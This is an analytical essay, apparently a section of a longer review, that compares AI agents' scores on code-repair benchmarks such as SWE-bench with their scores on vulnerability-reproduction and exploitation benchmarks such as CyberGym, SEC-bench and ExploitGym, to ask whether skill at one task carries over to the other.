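Older models may explain part of the gap between CVE-GENIE and SWE-Cycle. Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-GENIE on o4-mini, a small model from 2025, while SWE-Cycle tested models from 2026. They chose o4-mini partly because stronger models could cost $10 to $20 per CVE. But SEC-bench's builder also dates from 2025 and did better than any model in SWE-Cycle. ReproBench's models are as recent as SWE-Cycle's, and both benchmarks tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. It solved 78.1% of SWE-Cycle's environment tasks but got the service running for two of ReproBench's 30 firmware CVEs.

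## Does skill at one task carry over to the other?

A model may score much better on one test than another because the tests require different skills, or because one test gives it much less to start with. SWE-bench and CyberGym differ in both ways, so a gap between a model's scores on them is weak evidence about skill. Comparisons are more useful if they keep the model, the bugs or the training fixed and change only the task.

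### Models tuned for SWE-bench

The most direct claim that the skills are separate comes from the CyberGym team. In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran eleven models in the OpenHands scaffold. Other teams had fine-tuned three of these (trained an existing model further) to solve SWE-bench issues in that same scaffold. Each of the three has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. These are some of the results:

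| Model | Type | Success on CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym-32B | Tuned for SWE-bench | 0.1% |
| OpenHands-LM-32B | Tuned for SWE-bench | 1.7% |
| R2E-Gym-32B | Tuned for SWE-bench | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | General | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | General | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 17.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the tuned models generalize poorly, and that CyberGym and SWE-bench are therefore complementary. But whether the tuning helped depends on a difference:

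carry-over = CyberGym score after tuning − CyberGym score before tuning

The results include no scores for the 32-billion-parameter models before tuning, so they don't show whether tuning raised or lowered R2E-Gym-32B's score, which was 2% afterward.

The closest thing to a control is Qwen3-235B, a general model with seven times as many parameters as R2E-Gym-32B. It reproduced about 29 of the 1,507 vulnerabilities, compared with about 30 for R2E-Gym-32B, so a score of around 2% may have been normal for an open model of that period, whatever its training. The comparison is rough because Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion of its parameters at a time.

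SWE-Gym-32B reproduced only one or two vulnerabilities, possibly because tuning did some harm. However, a model's behavior during a run can also lower its score. OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 2.5%, and Wang and colleagues found that it often requested confirmation from the user, which ended the run.

The amount of reasoning can matter more than any of this. On a subset of 300 instances, GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning, with no extra training in security. The other three models that Wang and colleagues tested this way gained only 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points.

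The tuned models scored low, so whatever they had learned from SWE-bench was not enough to reproduce vulnerabilities. It may still have been part of what they needed.

### Coding scaffolds and security scaffolds

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with four different scaffolds. Two were designed for general coding and two for capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text.

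| Scaffold | Purpose | Success on CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Coding | 9.4% |
| Cybench agent | Security contests | 9.0% |
| Codex CLI | Coding | 7.4% |
| EnIGMA | Security contests | 7.2% |

The security scaffolds did no better on average than the general-purpose ones, which suggests that reproducing vulnerabilities does not require very different tools from ordinary programming. But the scaffolds did work differently. OpenHands chained shell commands together, while the security scaffolds relied more on writing scripts.

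The four scaffolds often succeeded on different instances. At least one of them succeeded on 18.4%, nearly double the best single result. If they had all solved the same instances, the combined figure would have been 9.4%. If their successes had been unrelated, it would have been about 29%:

1 − (0.906 × 0.910 × 0.926 × 0.928) ≈ 0.29

Wang and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the agents have complementary capabilities. But an agent's results also vary from run to run, so four runs of OpenHands alone would probably solve more instances in total than one run. Without knowing how many more, it is hard to say how much of the 18.4% came from differences between the scaffolds.

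Newer work also suggests that one scaffold can serve both tasks. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a general framework and tests it on SWE-bench Verified and CyberGym. Its CyberGym agent has a shell and a to-do list, which would be just as useful for fixing issues. The parts specific to CyberGym handle submission. One checks that the agent's summary still matches the described vulnerability, and another resubmits accepted inputs to reject crashes that don't happen every time.

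### PoCs and patches for the same bugs

SWE-bench and CyberGym share no bugs and use different programming languages. SEC-bench avoids both problems because its two tasks use the same C and C++ vulnerabilities. Lee and colleagues report that OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best success rates over all 200 instances, at 18.0% for PoCs and 34.0% for patches.

Lee and colleagues contrast these results with SWE-bench Verified, where the same model resolved over 60% of issues. The drop from over 60% to 34% between the two repair tasks is larger than the drop from 34% to 18% between repairing and triggering. Much of the gap between a SWE-bench score and a PoC score may therefore come from the language, the type of bug or the scaffold rather than from writing PoCs.

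To compare agents, Lee and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 80 of the instances. Each cell gives the success rate for patches, then for PoCs:

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8%, 12.5% | 31.2%, 8.8% | 20.0%, 1.2% |
| o3-mini | 31.2%, 10.0% | 12.5%, 5.0% | 17.5%, 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2%, 3.8% | 15.0%, 2.5% | 11.2%, 0.0% |

With SWE-agent, the three models rank in the same order at triggering vulnerabilities and at repairing them. Across all nine combinations of agent and model, those that repaired more vulnerabilities generally also triggered more, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two scores.

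This gives some support to the idea of a shared skill, but the numbers are small. The best PoC score in the table is ten successes out of 80. When Lee and colleagues ran SWE-agent with o3-mini five times, its success rate (apparently for patches) averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The 2.6-point gap between Claude and o3-mini on patches could therefore easily be chance. The PoC score for OpenHands with Claude was also twice as high on the full benchmark as on these 80 instances.

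The nine combinations aren't independent either, since they share models and scaffolds. Aider did badly on both tasks with every model, which raises the correlation. Lee and colleagues attribute the better results of SWE-agent and OpenHands to tools that help an agent work with a codebase. The ability to work with a codebase is a kind of shared skill, but it comes partly from the scaffold.

A stronger test would ask whether an agent succeeds at both tasks on the same bugs. If a is the share of bugs that it repairs and b the share that it triggers, then the share on which it does both must satisfy

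max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ both ≤ min(a, b)

and it would be about a × b if the two successes were unrelated. On SEC-bench, OpenHands with Claude repaired 68 of the 200 vulnerabilities and triggered 36. It could have done both for anywhere from none to 36 of them, and chance alone would give about 12. An actual count near 36 would mean that the same bugs were easy in both tasks. The published totals can't settle this, but the records of individual runs could.

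Even a large overlap between the bugs repaired and the bugs triggered would not by itself show that skill carries over. A bug in a small, well-documented project may be easier both to repair and to trigger, even if the two tasks share no steps.

### Repairing a bug with or without a PoC

CyberGym-E2E compares two settings on a larger scale and with newer models. Its patch-only setting supplies a PoC and crash log, while its end-to-end setting supplies neither. Shi and colleagues limited each run to 90 minutes and $10, but also tested Claude Opus 4.6 without the cost limit.

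| Model and scaffold | Repaired when given the PoC | Found and triggered a flaw | Share of its own crashes that it then stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 82.3% | 24.9% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 77.6% | 29.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 77.4% | 18.1% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 68.9% | 9.3% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 73% |
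| GPT-5.4, Codex | 87.1% | 67.9% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 84.1% | 39.7% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 83.0% | 47.4% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 98% |

The first five rows cover 615 tasks and the others cover 920. In every row, the agent did much better at repairing than at finding and triggering. The last column is the number of tasks on which the agent stopped its own crash, divided by the number on which it caused one. For GPT-5.4, that is 66.2% divided by 67.9%, or about 97%.

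A recent agent that can trigger a flaw can nearly always stop the resulting crash. The two settings differ in several other ways, so this does not show that triggering is the harder skill or that repair comes with it.

In the end-to-end setting, the agent chooses its own flaw. GPT-5.4 repaired only 87.1% of the flaws that Shi and colleagues chose, even though it had a PoC and a crash log for each. It probably did better on its own crashes because flaws an agent can find unaided tend to be simpler. For the older models, some of the lower percentages may come from runs that reached their limit after producing a PoC but before producing a working patch.

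The settings also mostly involve different flaws. GPT-5.4 completed 65.9% of the end-to-end tasks, but its patch also stopped the stored PoC for the intended flaw in only 22.2% of all end-to-end tasks. In about two thirds of its successes, it had apparently found and fixed a different flaw.

Finding the vulnerability also accounts for much of the difficulty. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced 51% of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which gives the agent a description of each one. The same model triggered a flaw on 24.9% of tasks in the end-to-end setting, where it had no description to work from.

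Cost limits lower the end-to-end scores further. More than half of Claude Opus 4.5's runs reached the $10 limit, because it costs much more per word than the other models. Removing the limit for Claude Opus 4.6 raised its triggering rate by 26.6 points but its patch-only rate by 1.7. An agent with a crash log can go almost straight to the fault, while one without it must spend money searching for it.

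The table shows a 44-point gap between repairing and triggering for Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, where it had a description of the vulnerability, it scored 67%, only 17 to 19 points below its patch-only scores, although the instances and limits differ. The patching agent still had an advantage, because a working PoC and a crash log contain far more information than a sentence or two of description.

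### When the best patcher is not the best at triggering

The models in the first five rows rank differently on the two tasks, which suggests that the tasks don't depend on a single skill. GPT-5.2-Codex was the worst at repairing flaws and the best at triggering them.

Some of the changes in ranking come from the cost limit. Under the limit, Claude Opus 4.6 was behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at triggering but slightly ahead at repairing. Without it, Opus 4.6 led on both. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19.2% of the end-to-end tasks with the limit, behind Gemini 3 Pro, and 34.1% without it, well ahead.

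Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code repaired 18.9 percentage points more of the flaws than GPT-5.2-Codex, but triggered 12.1 points fewer. The cost limit probably does not explain this difference. Sonnet had nearly stopped improving well before it reached the limits. It completed 10.4% of the end-to-end tasks with $5 and 10.6% with $10, and it gained nothing between 60 and 90 minutes. GPT-5.2-Codex was still improving at both limits.

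With 615 tasks, differences of this size are too large to be chance. They are the best sign in these results that a model can be relatively good at one task and bad at the other. But the two models ran in different scaffolds. The triggering score also includes discovery, so GPT-5.2-Codex may be better at finding flaws without being better at writing an input for a flaw that someone has described.

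The weakness was also gone in GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. Using the same scaffold, it ranked first on both tasks among the newer models tested under the cost limit.

The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, suggest a shared skill. Moving the model from Claude Code to OpenHands lowered its repair rate from 77.4% to 68.9% and its triggering rate from 18.1% to 9.3%. Shi and colleagues found that OpenHands often reads whole files into the model's context, the text it can process at once, while Claude Code searches for the relevant lines. Wasteful reading hurt performance on both tasks, which we would expect if both begin with the same searches, as they did for the GraphicsMagick bug.

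### Does training on one task help with the other?

Training experiments could answer the question more directly. A researcher could train a model only on resolving issues and measure the change in its CyberGym score, then train another copy only on reproducing vulnerabilities and measure the change in its SWE-bench score. No published study seems to do both, though several do part of this.

In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair vulnerabilities. They had agents plant 1,034 flaws in 80 C and C++ projects. A flaw counted only if the project's own tests still passed and a PoC triggered it in the altered program but not in the original. They then recorded stronger models solving tasks built on these flaws and fine-tuned three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on the successful runs.

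These results use GPT-5.4-mini as the stronger model. The training set contained none of PatchEval's three languages, and the table gives the stricter of PatchEval's two scores.

| Model | SEC-bench patches, before and after | PatchEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.0% → 9.3% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% → 16.7% | 3.9% → 12.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% → 72.7% | 12.2% → 14.8% |

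Practice at repairing C and C++ code therefore helped with repairs in other languages. The smallest model's gain on SEC-bench was about five of the 150 instances tested and could be luck, but all six combinations that Lbath and colleagues tried improved on both benchmarks. These gains are in repair, so they don't show whether the models also got better at writing PoCs.

The way Lbath and colleagues plant flaws also suggests why training on ordinary bugs might not teach a model to trigger vulnerabilities. SWE-Smith, which plants bugs to train agents for SWE-bench, accepts a bug if it makes an existing test fail. *CyberForge* requires all existing tests to still pass, so that the flaw appears only with a specially made input. A model can therefore get a lot of practice repairing SWE-Smith's bugs without ever having to invent an input that reveals one.

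Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) comes closer to testing transfer from coding to security. SWE-2.1 is a coding model that Cognition trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. These are the scores of SWE-2.1, its predecessor and three other models on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, and ExploitGym, which measures how often a model captures a hidden flag by exploiting a flaw as intended.

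| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| SWE-2.1 | 41.3% | 27.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 19.9% | 20.7% |
| Muse Wonder | 25.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3% | 34.5% |

From SWE-2 to SWE-2.1, the exploitation score more than doubled as the coding score rose by 17 points. Cognition says much of the coding gain came from targeting general intelligence and long tasks, which also improved other areas, especially cybersecurity. This is much stronger evidence for carry-over than the low scores of the tuned models from 2025 are against it. But the training was broad, so the exploitation gain can't be credited to issue resolution in particular, and exploiting a flaw takes more than reproducing it.

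Among the other models, a higher coding score did not always come with a higher exploitation score. Muse Wonder beat Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode but captured only about a ninth as many flags. A model that refuses to write an attack also fails the task, so the score alone doesn't show whether Muse Wonder lacked the skill.

Anthropic's account of its own models is similar to Cognition's. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a new model) describes it as a general model that was not specifically trained for cyber tasks. Opus 5 still did better on them than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic thinks any such skill probably reflects general gains. Anthropic gives the same explanation for Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skills.

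General ability did not improve every security skill equally. Opus 5 matched or beat the more powerful Mythos 5 on many general tests. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, it was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but well behind at turning them into working exploits. Reproducing a vulnerability falls between these two skills, since the agent has to cause the crash but not take control of the program.

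OpenAI has released a model specialized for security alongside the general model it came from. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives their scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 21% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 18% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 18% |

GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialized version of GPT-5.5, removed about a fifth of the general model's failures on each of ExploitGym and CyberGym. It gained 13.6 points on ExploitGym and 3.8 on CyberGym because GPT-5.5 had far fewer failures on CyberGym. The general model already had most of GPT-5.5-Cyber's ability to reproduce vulnerabilities. SWE-bench scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber would show whether security training helps or harms ordinary repairs, but none seem to have been published.

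### What the current scores can show

In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified issues but reproduced only 11.9% of CyberGym vulnerabilities. Developers now report high scores on both benchmarks. Anthropic's CyberGym scores rose from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) that both closed and open models now often exceed 80% on security leaderboards, including CyberGym's.

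R&D World (2026) collected SWE-bench scores from developers' own documents. Three of the models also have a CyberGym score:

| Model | CyberGym | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | 77.8% | 93.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 80.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 58.6% | Not given |

These scores show that one model can do both tasks well, and they make a strong trade-off between the skills unlikely. But they do not show that the skills are the same. Newer models are larger, train on more data and reason for longer, so their scores on almost any two tests will rise together.

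GPT-5.5 trails Mythos 5 by only two points on CyberGym, a gap that could be due to chance with 1,507 instances, but by 21.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Models that are about equally good at reproducing vulnerabilities can apparently differ widely in how well they resolve issues.

The broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro may account for some of that gap. Mythos 5's score of 80.3% is about 587 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's automated review passed 531 of those tasks, so even if Mythos 5 solved all 531, it must also have passed at least 56 of the other 200. It may have guessed requirements that the issues never mention, remembered them from training, or passed because the tests were too lenient.

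Memorization can also make a model's scores on the two tasks differ. It affected the SWE-bench Verified results that OpenAI examined, but Shi and colleagues found no sign of it on their end-to-end tasks. Without a cost limit, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.2% of the tasks based on flaws disclosed before its training data ended and 34.8% of those based on later flaws. If memorization raises only SWE-bench scores, two equally skilled models can score differently there but the same on a security test.

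High SWE-bench scores also do not guarantee good security patches. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, tested the same model in Claude Code on a benchmark that requires fixing vulnerabilities without breaking the program. It scored 59.8% for function and 19.0% for security. Fable 5's safeguards against misuse might have interfered with some of the work, but the gap between the two scores suggests that it often wrote code that worked but was still insecure.

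As scores approach 100%, even a record of individual successes becomes less useful. Suppose Mythos 5's scores of 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 83.8% on CyberGym came from two tasks on the same bugs. By the earlier rule, it would succeed at both tasks on between 79.3% and 83.8% of the bugs. If the successes were unrelated, the figure would be 80.0%, only 3.8 points below the maximum. On SEC-bench in 2025, unrelated successes would have given 6.1% and the greatest possible overlap 18.0%, which left much more room to detect a connection. The older, weaker agents are therefore better subjects for this analysis, unless someone builds a harder pair of tasks on shared bugs.

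Developers are moving to other tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a SWE-bench Verified score for Claude Opus 5 but no CyberGym score. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included neither test, though it kept SWE-bench Pro and several tests of exploitation. One of those, ExploitBench, is already too easy for the strongest models, with OpenAI reporting a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra.
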